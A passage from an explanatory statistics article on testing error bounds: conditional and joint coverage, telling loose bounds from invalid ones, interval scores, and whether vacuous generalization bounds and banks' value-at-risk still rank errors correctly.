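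A tester can also group cases by the size of the bound and compare coverage between small and large bounds. This works for images and text, where slabs make little sense. It also matters to anyone who plans to act only when the bound is small (a later section covers coverage after selection). But if every bound has the same size, there is only one group, and its coverage is the marginal coverage.

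Grouping by the true value is a mistake when testing coverage for given inputs. Extreme outcomes are most likely to fall outside their intervals, so a group of them can have zero coverage even when the bound has the correct coverage for every input.

### Training a classifier to find the failures

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, turn the problem into a prediction task. If a classifier can learn from the inputs where the bound fails, then conditional coverage doesn't hold. Their measure, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), takes five steps:

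1. Label each test case Z = 1 if the realized error is within the bound, and Z = 0 if it is not.
2. Divide the test cases at random into, say, five parts.
3. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to estimate h(x), the probability that the bound covers a case with input x.
4. On the part left out, compute the loss from always predicting 1−α, and subtract the loss from predicting h(x).
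5. Average these differences over all m cases.

As a formula, with ℓ for the loss:

ERT(h) = (1/m) · Σ [ℓ(1−α, Zᵢ) − ℓ(h(xᵢ), Zᵢ)]

The loss must be proper, which means that predicting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss. If conditional coverage holds, the bound has probability 1−α of holding for every input, so no classifier can have a lower expected loss than always predicting 1−α.

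Braun and colleagues recommend a version called L1-ERT, whose loss is ℓ(p, Z) = sign(p − (1−α)) · (1−α − Z). The score is the negative of this loss. At a 90% level, where the classifier predicts coverage above 90%, each hit adds 0.1 to the score and each miss subtracts 0.9. Where it predicts coverage below 90%, each miss adds 0.9 and each hit subtracts 0.1.

For an input with true coverage p(x), the expected score is |p(x) − 0.9| if the classifier places p(x) on the correct side of 90%, and −|p(x) − 0.9| if it does not. The expected score of a classifier that always picks the correct side is therefore the average distance between true coverage and the nominal level. In the example with 99% and 54% coverage, this is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 36 = 14.4 points. A classifier that mistook half of the hard cases for easy ones would score only 7.2 points.

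ERT is a lower bound on the violation because a better classifier can raise the expected score up to the true value but not beyond it. The same holds for any proper loss. Squared loss gives a lower bound on the average squared distance between p(x) and 1−α, but the classifier then has to estimate p(x) accurately, not just whether it is above or below 1−α.

The lower bound applies to the expected score, so a single estimate can be too high by chance, or negative. With 1,500 test cases and a 90% level, the standard error is about 0.8 points when there is no violation. Trying many classifiers and reporting the highest score brings back the bias that comes from picking the worst slab. A score near zero may only mean that the classifier was weak or that its inputs don't reveal which cases are hard.

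ERT can also separate over-coverage from under-coverage. The over-coverage part keeps only the cases where h(x) is above 1−α, and the under-coverage part keeps only those where it is below. In the running example, each part is 7.2 points. They are equal because marginal coverage is exactly the nominal 90%, and true over-coverage minus true under-coverage always equals marginal coverage minus the nominal level. Braun and colleagues checked this split by testing ideal 90% bounds against an 80% target. The over-coverage part should be 10 points and the under-coverage part zero, and the estimates agreed.

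### How the diagnostics compare

To compare the diagnostics, Braun and colleagues simulated data with eight inputs, of which only one affected the spread of the outcome. They tested a constant 90% bound, calibrated on 3,000 cases, and an ideal bound computed from the true distribution. The constant bound covers nearly all cases where the spread is smallest and about two-thirds where it is largest. Its true average distance from 90% was 9.8 points. With 1,500 test cases, the diagnostics gave these results:

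| Diagnostic | Constant bound | Ideal bound | Value if conditional coverage is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points | 0 |
| Coverage gap | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | 0 |
| Lowest coverage in any group | 86.8% | 88.1% | 90% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% | 90% |
| Deviation by size of bound | 0.4 points | 1.3 points | 0 |

Only L1-ERT gave the right answer for both bounds. The coverage gap was nearly the same for both. It was calculated over groups from a clustering algorithm that had no information about which inputs were relevant. Seven of the eight were irrelevant, so each group mixed easy and hard cases. The paper's rule gives about six groups at this sample size, and random variation alone would then produce a gap of about 1.5 points, which is close to the gap measured for each bound.

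Worst-slab coverage correctly flagged the constant bound, but it would also have led a tester to reject the ideal one. Even with 5,000 test cases, the coverage gap was nearly the same for both bounds, and with 50,000, worst-slab coverage still indicated that the ideal bound failed.

The simulation suits ERT fairly well, since a single input explains all the failures and a good classifier can find it. On eight real datasets, where the true violation is unknown, Braun and colleagues compared classifiers by expressing each one's L1-ERT as a percentage of the highest value that any classifier found on the same dataset. LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, averaged 69%, and the best neural network averaged 73%. The grouping behind the coverage gap averaged 34%, so a test that relies on it can miss much of the violation. Braun and colleagues suggest LightGBM as the default because it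 takes about 2.4 seconds per 1,000 cases on an ordinary processor.

Better conditional coverage may not require much larger prediction sets. On the six datasets with a single outcome that Braun and colleagues tested, dividing each error by an estimated spread before calibration gave a lower L1-ERT than a constant bound every time, and a smaller average size on five of the six. On the sixth, a banking dataset, L1-ERT fell from 9.8 to 1.4 points while the average size grew by 12%. Braun and colleagues conclude that better conditional coverage often comes with larger sets, and some of the methods they tested do show this. Dividing by the estimated spread therefore seems a sensible adjustment to try first.

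### Several bounds that must hold together

A controller may need bounds on a vehicle's position, speed and heading to hold at the same moment. If each bound has 90% coverage and the misses are independent, all three hold together only about 73% of the time (0.9³). With ten such bounds, the rate falls to about 35%. This rate is called joint coverage, and testing each bound separately doesn't measure it.

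Three 90% bounds can hold together less often than they would if their errors were independent. They hold together 70% of the time if their misses never coincide, and 90% if their misses always coincide. Dividing the allowed miss rate by the number of bounds, which gives each of the three a level of 96.7%, keeps joint coverage at 90% or more however the errors depend on each other. If the errors are independent, a level of 0.9^(1/3), or 96.5%, is enough, so the correction is only slightly more conservative than necessary. For errors that follow a bell curve, the correction makes each bound 29% larger than a 90% bound.

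Dividing the miss rate becomes impractical for long sequences. A plan with 100 steps would need a 99.9% bound at each step, and a split conformal bound at that level is infinite with fewer than 999 calibration cases.

The developer can instead calibrate on whole runs. For each calibration run, the developer divides the error at every step by its estimated spread and records the largest ratio. Multiplying the kth smallest of these ratios by the estimated spread at each step gives bounds that hold at every step of a run simultaneously, at the nominal level. The rank argument for split conformal prediction applies unchanged, with each run as one case, so nine runs are enough for a finite 90% bound. The runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

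Joint coverage is also an average over inputs, so it can be high overall but low for a hard group. Suppose three bounds each cover 99% of easy cases and 54% of hard ones, with easy and hard cases in the same proportions as before, and misses are independent within each group. All three bounds hold in 81% of cases overall, more than the 73% expected if misses were independent across all cases, but in only 16% of hard cases.

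## How can a loose bound be told from an invalid one?

The tests so far count how often a bound holds or fails. They can show that a bound fails too often, but if it almost never fails, they give little information about how much smaller it could be. To measure that, a tester has to compare the size of each bound with the size of the error.

### Coverage above the nominal level

A 90% bound that covers 97% of cases is valid, because it only has to cover at least 90%. However, over-coverage is not evidence of quality. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasts by language models, notes that a model would have perfect coverage if it always answered with a range from minus infinity to plus infinity.

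In practice, a valid bound can be too loose to be informative. Gorriz simulated several bounds on a classifier's error rate, including one that made a cautious allowance for unknown dependence between cross-validation folds. That bound was 1 for every sample size from 50 to 5,000, while the true error rate was about 0.22. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound always holds but doesn't narrow the range of possible error rates.

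Once coverage is high, enlarging the bound also barely changes it. If errors follow a bell curve, making an exact 90% bound 41% larger raises its coverage to 98%, and doubling it raises coverage to 99.9%. Tripling it leaves fewer than one miss per million cases. A test on 100 cases would usually show no misses whether the bound was twice or a hundred times too large.

Whether over-coverage counts against a method depends on the purpose. In the *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (2025), a particle physics competition, contestants had to give intervals that contained the true value 68.27% of the time. The organisers multiplied the average interval width by a penalty factor that was 1 near that coverage and much larger on either side, so over-coverage lost points.

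High coverage can come from accurate estimates as well as from wide ranges. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) had AI agents measure a material's thermal properties and state a 95% range for each. It describes coverage above 95% as cautious rather than better. On tasks where the agents' simulator lacked some of the physics, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 99% coverage and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 94%. But Fable's scores imply that its ranges were typically no more than about 5% wide from end to end, so its coverage came mostly from accurate estimates.

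### Differences and ratios

The simplest measure of looseness is the difference U(x) − e, which is in the same units as the error. Gorriz calls this difference "tightness", although a larger value means a looser bound. In one simulation, Hoeffding's bound, computed from a classifier's errors on its own training data, averaged 15 percentage points above the true error rate with 50 cases and 2 points above with 5,000.

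Differences are hard to compare across problems with different scales. Numerical analysts, who approximate the solutions of differential equations and estimate how wrong the approximations are, therefore use a ratio called the effectivity index:

effectivity = U / e

An index value of 10 means the bound is ten times the error, and a value below 1 means the bound is invalid because it is smaller than the error. *A posteriori error analysis, Pod-Deim reduced order geometrically parametrized models* (2026) credits Babuška and Rheinboldt with introducing the index in 1978.

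In that field, an error estimate is "reliable" if the error never exceeds some constant times the estimate, and "efficient" if the estimate never exceeds some constant times the error. Reliability in this sense is weaker than validity, because with a constant of 5 the error could be five times the estimate.

*A posteriori error analysis, Pod-Deim reduced order geometrically parametrized models* tests several estimates for a simplified model of a physical problem on varying shapes. One estimate averaged 232 to 450 times the error, depending on the size of the simplified model. According to the paper, it is this large because it includes equations for parts of the grid outside the shape. These figures divide an absolute quantity by a relative error, so some of the excess may reflect the scale of the solution rather than looseness. Another estimate, which measures only one source of error, was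 about 0.006 times the error.

A large bound can still be tight if the error itself is large. *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems* (Damircheli, 2026) derives upper and lower error bounds for neural networks that approximate solutions to problems such as phase change. In one test, the two bounds nearly coincided, but the networks' errors were larger than the solution itself. Recalibrating the bounds would not help in that case, because only a better network can reduce the error.

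The effectivity index, U/e, works well when e is the error of a whole solution, which is rarely close to zero. But a single prediction can be almost exactly right, which makes U/e enormous. If errors are normally distributed, the expected value of U/e is infinite, so a sample average depends mainly on the few smallest errors. Using e/U instead avoids this problem.

### The required scale factor

The required scale factor is the smallest multiplier that gives the bounds nominal coverage. It equals the ⌈(1−α)m⌉-th smallest of the m ratios of realized error to bound. The bounds are loose if this factor is below one and invalid if it is above one.

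For bound A in the ten-case example from the first section, the ratios run from 0.20 to 0.27, and the ninth smallest is 5/19, or about 0.26. The table gives all the measures for the three bounds (the score in the last two rows is explained below):

| | Bound A | Bound B | Bound C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average bound minus error | 16.9 | 4.0 | −2.75 |
| Effectivity, lowest to highest | 3.7 to 5.0 | 0.95 to 9.5 | 0.5 |
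| Required scale factor | 0.26 | 0.95 | 2 |
| Average size after scaling | 5.9 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| Score before scaling | 22.4 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| Score after scaling | 6.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 |

Before scaling, A's bounds were more than twice as large as B's on average. After scaling, A's bounds average 5.9 and B's average 9.0, and both methods cover nine of ten cases. Nearly all of A's excess was a constant multiple, which is easy to remove. C's factor is exactly 2, and any smaller factor would leave all ten cases uncovered.

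These factors are exact because the ten cases are the whole population. In a real test the cases would be a sample, and the factors would be guaranteed only for that sample. A guarantee for new cases needs the position from split conformal prediction, ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, which is 10 for ten cases at 90%. The factors would then be 0.27 for A, 1.05 for B and still 2 for C, so B would have to be enlarged by 5% instead of shrunk by 5%.

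With more data, a tester can compute a confidence interval for the factor. For 100 independent cases at a 90% level, the 95% confidence interval runs from the 84th to the 96th smallest ratio. The bound is loose if the whole interval is below one and invalid if the whole interval is above one. If the interval includes one, the test is inconclusive. For normally distributed errors and a bound that is exactly right, the interval would typically run from about 0.84 to 1.19, so a factor of 0.9 from 100 cases is weak evidence of looseness.

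This rule gives the same verdict as counting misses, because the interval is entirely below one only with four or fewer misses and entirely above one only with 17 or more. The rule also estimates how far off the bound is.

### The interval score

The interval score combines size and misses in one number. For an interval from l to u and a true value y, it is:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) · (l − y)₊ + (2/α) · (y − u)₊

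The plus sign means a negative difference counts as zero. Lower scores are better. *QuantSightBench* attributes the score to Winkler (1972), while *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) cites Gneiting and Raftery (2007). If the interval extends U on each side of the prediction, half the score is U + (e − U)₊/α, the version in the table above.

Because the score weights misses by a factor of 1/α, making a bound one unit larger adds one unit to the score in every case and subtracts 1/α units in each case that the bound still misses. These changes cancel out when the share of misses is α. A forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected score by stating the true 1−α limit, which makes the score proper.

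Weston and colleagues illustrate the score with a material whose true conductivity is 0.70. At the 95% level and on a logarithmic scale, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, and a range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60. Both ranges contain the true value, so coverage can't distinguish them. A range of 1.15 to 1.25, which misses the true value, scores 8.66. *QuantSightBench* also uses logarithms, so that questions with very large answers don't dominate the average.

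The Higgs competition's score did not account for how far the true value fell outside an interval. In principle, a contestant could state intervals of almost no width for the hardest third of the cases and still reach 68% coverage by widening the rest. The interval score would heavily penalize the large misses in that hardest third.

However, a good interval score doesn't show that a bound is valid, so coverage still needs its own test. Multiplying C by 1.9 gives bounds that are 5% too small in all ten cases. Their coverage is zero, but their score of 8.0 is better than the 10.0 of B, which is valid.

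### A case where one factor was enough

Many models state a standard deviation u instead of a bound. The usual check is to divide each signed error E by its u and compute the variance of the results, which should be close to 1. A variance below 1 means the stated uncertainties are too large. In *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics*, Pernot (2023) took a simulated dataset of 5,000 cases with correct uncertainties, doubled all the uncertainties, and got a variance of 0.26, close to the expected 0.25.

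Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, applied this check to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 2,040 cases of diffusion data. The variance was 0.5, so the uncertainties were too large by a factor of about √2. If the errors followed a bell curve, a 90% bound built from them would cover 98% of cases.

Dividing every uncertainty by √2 brought the variance to 1. The rescaled uncertainties also passed a stricter test, which compares the errors with those expected from the stated uncertainties as the most uncertain cases are removed (a later section explains these confidence curves). The distance between the observed and expected curves fell from 9.5, far above the 95% limit of 1.1, to 0.77, just under the new limit of 0.83.

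A more elaborate recalibration of the same model, by Palmer and colleagues, did worse on this test. Its overall variance was 0.96, but its smaller uncertainties were quite inaccurate, and its distance of 1.5 exceeded the limit of 0.91. The simple division worked because the original uncertainties were too large by about the same proportion throughout their range. Pernot says dividing would not have worked for the other datasets in the study.

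The variance measures spread around the average error, so it doesn't change if all predictions are off by a similar amount. If the stated standard deviation is correct but every prediction is shifted up by one standard deviation, the variance is still 1, but a 90% bound covers only 74% of cases.

A correct variance also doesn't guarantee the right coverage at every level. One of Pernot's simulated datasets has correct standard deviations but heavy-tailed errors (a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom). If bounds were calculated from those standard deviations by assuming a normal distribution, they would have to be multiplied by 0.92 at the 90% level, 1.00 at 95% and 1.26 at 99% to reach their stated coverage. Without that scaling, the 90% bound would be loose and the 99% bound invalid, so the scale factor has to be calculated at the level the system will use.

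Uncertainties that are too large can cancel out others that are too small. Pernot replaced correct uncertainties with values scattered closely around a single number, and the variance was still 1.02.

### A case where the excess came from the method

A recent example from particle physics shows what calibration can gain and what it loses. Physicists simulate quantum fields on a grid and get noisy measurements at a series of time points. They want to use these measurements to estimate the average, over a window of energies, of a spectral function, which describes how strongly the field responds at each energy. Infinitely many spectral functions fit the measurements, but causality requires them to be nonnegative.

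*The Causal Bootstrap* (Abbott, Fields and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that considers every non-negative spectral function whose χ² is below a cut-off and reports the lowest and highest values of the average. Here χ² measures misfit to the data, accounting for the noise. *Positivity, Noise, and Cones* (Abbott, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines that cut-off.

With 22 time points, the original 95% cut-off for χ² is 33.9. The true values of all 22 measurements together have a 95% chance of being within that misfit, but the physicist wants only one number. In the simplest case, where a fixed combination of the measurements gives that number and the noise doesn't conflict with positivity, the interval extends √33.9 = 5.8 standard deviations on each side. A single number needs only 1.96, so the interval is about three times as wide as it needs to be. In practice, the noise usually does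 conflict with positivity, which uses up some of the allowed misfit and narrows the interval.

The new calibration tests each possible value of the average separately:

1. Fix the average at the value and find the best fit to the data.
2. Simulate many new datasets from that fit.
3. In each simulated dataset, record how much χ² rises when the average has to equal the value.
4. Keep the value if the rise in the real data is no larger than the 95% quantile of the simulated rises.

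Abbott and colleagues compared the two methods in 1,000 mock experiments with a known true answer. The uncalibrated intervals were larger and contained the truth much more often than their nominal levels of 68% and 95%. The coverage of the calibrated intervals matched both levels within sampling error, which is about 1.5 percentage points at 68% and 0.7 at 95%. The uncalibrated method returns an empty interval if nothing fits well enough, and the comparison counted each empty interval as a miss.

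The textbook cut-off for a single number, 3.84 at the 95% level, removed much of the over-coverage at 68% but far less at 95%. That cut-off assumes a simpler relation between the measurements and the average than this problem has.

The original cut-off guarantees at least nominal coverage if the noise is Gaussian with a known covariance. The calibrated one treats a fitted spectral function as the true one, so its coverage could be too low. In tests at three sample sizes, Abbott and colleagues found no statistically significant shortfall. The calibrated cut-off seems a good trade for estimating a physical quantity, but someone who needs a guarantee would have reason to keep the original's wider intervals.

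### Where looseness comes from

Proofs often use constants that cover the worst case. Heravifard and Hejranfar (2026), in *CS-PIKAN*, trained neural networks to solve nine differential equation problems, with three training runs each. Their error bounds are based on the residual, which measures how badly a network's solution violates the equation. All 27 bounds held, with these effectivities:

| Type of problem | Training runs | Effectivity |
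|---|---|---|
| Advection (transport by a flow) | 12 | 4.9 to 7.8 |
| Heat conduction | 9 | 9.2 to 21.4 |
| Poisson equation (a steady state) | 6 | 47 to 332 |

Heravifard and Hejranfar trace the looseness of the Poisson bounds to two steps in the proof. The bound multiplies the residual by the square of a Poincaré constant, which limits how large a function of a given steepness can be. Their computable value for that square is 4 to 8 times larger than necessary on these domains. The bound also gives full weight to rapid oscillations in the residual, although these cause little error in the solution. The advection bounds use no Poincaré constant.

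Worst-case assumptions about the data have a similar effect. Hoeffding's bound uses only the fact that each loss is between 0 and 1. Bernstein-type bounds also use the variance of the losses, which is very small if a classifier is almost always right. On the easiest problem that Gorriz simulated, with 200 cases and a true error rate of 0.03%, Hoeffding's bound averaged 8.7% and the Bernstein-type bound averaged 1.0%.

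A bound can also be loose because its guarantee covers more claims than the user needs. The physics cut-off covers 22 measurements instead of one number. A union bound also loosens the result, because it divides the allowed miss rate among many claims (a later section uses one to cover many abstention thresholds at once). Sometimes the extra claims are necessary. If a classifier is tested on its own training data, a strict guarantee has to cover every classifier that training could have chosen. In Gorriz's simulations, a bound that covered all linear classifiers was 1 with up to 200 cases and still 0.44, twice the true error rate, with 5,000.

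A developer who doesn't know the noise level has to assume an upper limit, which also makes the bound larger. If that limit is twice the true level, the part of the bound that depends on it doubles. The dependence between folds is also unknown, and Gorriz attributes the bound that stayed at 1 to the protection against errors in estimating that dependence.

### When one factor removes the excess

Rescaling by a single factor works if every bound is too large by about the same proportion. This was roughly true of the diffusion data, and it would be true of a proven bound that was loose only because of one constant multiplying the whole formula.

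No single factor would make all 27 bounds for differential equations both valid and tight. Dividing them by 4.9, the lowest effectivity, would keep them all valid on these runs, but the loosest would still be 68 times the error. Dividing them by 47 would suit the Poisson problems but make the other 21 bounds invalid. Each type of problem needs its own factor, and even among the Poisson runs the effectivity varies sevenfold.

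An overall factor of exactly 1 can hide the same problem. In the previous section's example, a constant 90% bound had an overall factor of 1 but covered 99% of easy cases and 54% of hard ones. If the errors follow a bell curve, the factor is 0.64 for the easy cases, where the bound is loose, and 2.2 for the hard ones, where it is invalid.

A tester can check for this by computing the factor separately for several groups, or for small and large bounds. If the factors agree within their confidence intervals, one factor is enough. Otherwise the developer needs a better estimate of how the error varies with the input, because no single factor will make the bounds both tight and valid.

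### Errors with a common cause

All these measures assume that the realized error equals the true error. If the prediction and the reference value share a mistake, it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the realized error is too small.

Suppose a model learns from a faulty sensor, and the tester takes the true values from the same sensor. The model's own error has a standard deviation of 1, and the sensor's error, which the model reproduces, has a standard deviation of 2. The two errors are independent and normally distributed. A constant 90% bound of 3 would appear to cover 99.7% of cases, because the test measures only the model's own error. The bound would look very loose, with a required scale factor of 0.55. But its true coverage is 82%, so it is invalid. Shrinking it by the measured factor would cut true coverage to 54%.

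The agents that measured thermal properties produced a real example. Weston and colleagues found that on tasks where the simulator lacked some of the physics, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true properties 62% of the time, but its range for a further measurement of the same sample contained the true value every time. The incomplete simulator could still predict measurements well with the wrong properties, so a tester who checked only the measurements would have seen perfect coverage.

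Shared sampling error can also have a large effect. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) examines how the retailer Zalando could choose fast-moving metrics to stand in for slow ones in its experiments. One selection method scored 0.249 when its decisions and their payoffs were based on different customers, and 0.562 when both were based on the same customers. The second score was higher because the same chance fluctuations affected both the decisions and the payoffs.

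Provenzano avoided shared sampling error by randomly splitting the customers in each experiment into two halves. Splitting can't remove a fault that affects every measurement, such as a miscalibrated sensor. To deal with such a fault, the tester needs reference values from a different instrument or method.

Errors in different test cases can also share a cause. If one weather pattern produces the same forecast error in 1,000 towns, a 90% bound will cover all of them on nine days out of ten. A required scale factor calculated from a single day would mainly reflect that day's weather.

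## Can a bound that is far too large still rank errors correctly?

A bound that is far too large can still rank errors correctly if it is too large by the same factor in every case. Multiplying every bound by a thousand can change their coverage, but it doesn't change their order.

The same is true of any strictly increasing change g, meaning a formula that always turns a larger number into a larger result:

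U(x₁) < U(x₂) exactly when g(U(x₁)) < g(U(x₂))

Changing the bounds without changing their order leaves ranking quality the same, because ranking quality depends only on how comparisons between pairs of cases match the errors. Adding a constant to every bound preserves their order, and so does squaring every bound, since bounds are never negative.

In the ten-case example from the first section, multiplying bound A by 1,000 gives values from 5,000 to 41,000 for errors of at most 10, but the bound still ranks the errors perfectly. It also ranks them perfectly when divided by 1,000, although it then covers none of them.

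Validity and ranking quality are independent because all four combinations can occur. A and C both rank perfectly, but only A is valid. B is valid but doesn't rank at all, and a constant bound of 5 would be invalid and wouldn't rank either. A valid bound can even rank backwards. For example, a bound equal to 20 minus the error covers all ten cases but is largest where the error is smallest.

We therefore can't expect calibration to improve a ranking. Split conformal prediction only shifts or rescales error estimates, which preserves their order (apart from ties where bounds are cut off at zero). Control engineers who shrink a proven constant also preserve the ranking if that constant multiplies the whole formula. Conversely, Pernot points out that ranking statistics can't test calibration, because they don't depend on scale.

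### When looseness varies

Real bounds are rarely too large by exactly the same factor. Suppose two cases have errors e₁ < e₂, and their bounds are c₁ and c₂ times those errors. The bounds are in the right order only if

c₁/c₂ < e₂/e₁

If every bound in a set is between L and H times the realized error, the bounds always rank two cases correctly when their errors differ by more than a factor of H/L, but may misrank cases whose errors are closer. A bound that is always 1,000 times the error can therefore rank cases better than one that varies between one and three times the error.

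For the differential equations in the previous section, the 12 advection bounds are certain to order two runs correctly if their errors differ by more than a factor of 1.6 (7.8/4.9). Across all 27 runs, the errors must differ by more than a factor of 68 for the order to be certain.

Capping a bound also loses ranking information. Suppose no error in the ten-case example can exceed 10, and every larger value of A is replaced with 10. The capped bounds are still valid, but the eight cases with the largest errors now tie, so 28 of the 45 possible pairs can no longer be ranked. The same problem arises when bounds on error rates are capped at 100%. Someone who wants a ranking should keep the uncapped numbers.

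The invariance argument also covers only the order of the bounds themselves. Suppose a planner compares an option with a gain of 10 and an error bound of 1 to an option with a gain of 12 and an error bound of 2. Subtracting the bounds gives 9 and 10, so the planner prefers the second option. If the bounds were ten times as large, the results would be 0 and −8, and it would prefer the first. A system that combines a bound with another quantity therefore needs the right scale as well as the right order. This applies to reinforcement learning methods that subtract an uncertainty penalty from a reward, which a later section covers.

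### Bounds on how well neural networks generalize

Machine learning researchers have tested whether bounds that are too large to be informative can still rank errors correctly. A network's generalization gap is its error rate on new data minus its error rate on the training data. Theorists have proved many upper bounds on this gap that can be computed from just the training data and the trained network. For modern networks, most of these bounds are vacuous, which means they allow an error rate of 100% or more.

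*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard defence of these bounds, which is that the constants in the proofs are needlessly large and the bounds are meant to identify what matters for generalization. By the invariance argument, this defence works if a common constant is the only problem, in which case the bounds should rank networks correctly.

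Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers on two datasets, varying batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimization method. They stopped training when the training loss reached a fixed threshold, so that differences in it would not affect the comparison. For each network they computed about 40 measures, some taken from proven bounds and others from experiments. Many of the bounds omitted constant factors, which doesn't affect a ranking, or smaller terms, which can change it if those terms differ between networks.

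Each measure's score was its Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order (the next section covers ranking scores). Measures of sharpness, including PAC-Bayesian bounds, scored best overall. These bounds apply to networks with randomly perturbed weights, and they are smaller if the network still fits its training data after larger perturbations.

Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly. A bound that multiplies the spectral norms of the layers, which limit how much each layer can stretch its input, had a strong negative correlation with the gap. A user would need to know when to reverse such a ranking, because Jiang and colleagues found negative correlations specifically when the training procedure added randomness. If a ranking were reliably backwards, it would be as useful as a correct one, and *On margin-based generalization prediction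 in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that τ can reveal such inverse relationships.

A high τ can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues considered a measure that ranks networks only by depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would have a τ of 0.362, or about 68% of pairs in the right order, because depth affected the gap in these experiments. They therefore also computed τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, averaged the results for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. The depth measure scores only 0.11 this way, because it has no information about the other six settings.

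Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averaging still hides failures. They compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, varying width, depth, learning rate and training set size. For each type of change, they calculated how often each measure was wrong about whether the gap would grow or shrink, and they judged the measure by its worst result instead of its average. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, but every measure was wrong 100% of the time for at least one change.

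This standard is severe because one reversed comparison gives a measure the lowest possible score. The results for individual settings were better. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, and measures based on the size of the weights predicted the effect of changing the learning rate better than the others did. The effects of width and depth were hard to predict with any of the measures, although some PAC-Bayesian measures were right in a large share of cases. The follow-up *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) found a similar pattern. PAC-Bayesian measures had the best overall correlation, but many measures failed completely on at least one pair of groups.

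Overestimating every error by the same factor can't cause these failures. Dziugaite and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some of the best available bounds grew with the size of the training set while the actual error shrank. If a bound doubles while the error halves, the ratio of bound to error quadruples.

If a bound on a linear classifier's error is proportional to the length of its weight vector, doubling all the weights after training doubles the bound but doesn't change the classifier's predictions. Two classifiers that make identical predictions can therefore have very different bounds.

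Some vacuous bounds do contain information about which networks generalize better, but none of those tested was reliable for every change to the training. Fresh data is a better guide for someone who only wants to choose a network, because 10,000 labelled cases give the error rate to within about one percentage point. The bounds would be useful for explaining why one network generalizes better than another.

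Recent work on individual predictions also finds that how well an uncertainty estimate ranks errors can differ from how well it matches their size. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained groups of ten networks to predict the energies of molecular configurations. Each group also produced a variance for every prediction, based on the networks' own estimates and on how much their predictions differed. In one experiment, the researchers trained the networks on only the lower-energy half of each molecule's configurations, then tested them at higher energies.

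The stated variances ranked the errors better at high energies than at familiar ones, but their calibration error was about four times as large at high energies, and about seven times as large for networks first trained on less accurate energies that took less computation. The variances were far too small, and a correction fitted on the familiar energies did not fix this. Tolloso and colleagues explain that high-energy errors are larger and therefore easier to rank, but their size is harder to predict.

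At high energies, the networks with the extra training had worse calibration but better ranking than those without it. They also gained more from using the stated uncertainty to choose 500 new training examples from a pool of 2,500. Choosing the examples only requires knowing which predictions are the most uncertain.

### Banks' bounds on daily losses

A bank's value-at-risk, the 99% bound on its daily trading loss, is a harder case because the risk changes from day to day. A useful bound should rise before losses grow.

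*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses confidential daily figures from six large US banks for January 1998 to March 2000, with slightly earlier data for one bank. For four banks, the average bound was between 1.6 and 3.3 times the loss the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days. Losses exceeded the bound on 16 of 3,640 bank-days, whereas they would have exceeded an exact 99% bound on about 36.

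Fourteen of the 16 misses came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. The miss rate in those three months was 3.6%, compared with 0.06% for the rest of the period. The banks' bounds barely reacted. For most banks with misses, they were between 20% lower and 30% higher than in the previous three months.

Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' models with GARCH, a standard formula that forecasts volatility from recent volatility and the latest surprise. It used only each bank's past profits and losses, not its current holdings. For four of the five banks with misses, the GARCH bounds rose by 80% to 250% in the crisis. Over the whole period, they averaged about half the size of the banks' bounds and had a miss rate of 1.2%. Some misses still clustered. The first 165 days of forecasts used data from those same days, but results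 for the remaining days were similar.

Only some of the reasons the banks' bounds were too large preserve the ranking. Profits included fees, which the bounds did not allow for. If fee income were constant, it would shift every bound by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, which brought the average miss rate close to 1%. But the misses became more clustered, with more of them falling in the 1998 crisis. A constant shift can therefore correct the number of misses without making the bounds respond to risk.

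Several banks also added up separate bounds for different parts of their portfolio, as if all the parts would have their worst day together. How much this overstates the total depends on what the bank holds. Suppose a bank has two independent desks whose results follow bell curves centred on zero. If both desks have a bound of 6, the correct combined bound is √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5, and the sum is 12. If the next day's bounds are 10 and 1, the correct combined bound is about 10.05, and the sum is 11. Adding the bounds therefore wrongly ranks the first day as riskier than the second.

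Canadian banks were even more conservative. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, read daily figures off the graphs in six banks' annual reports and found two misses in 7,354 trading days, where 74 would be expected. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

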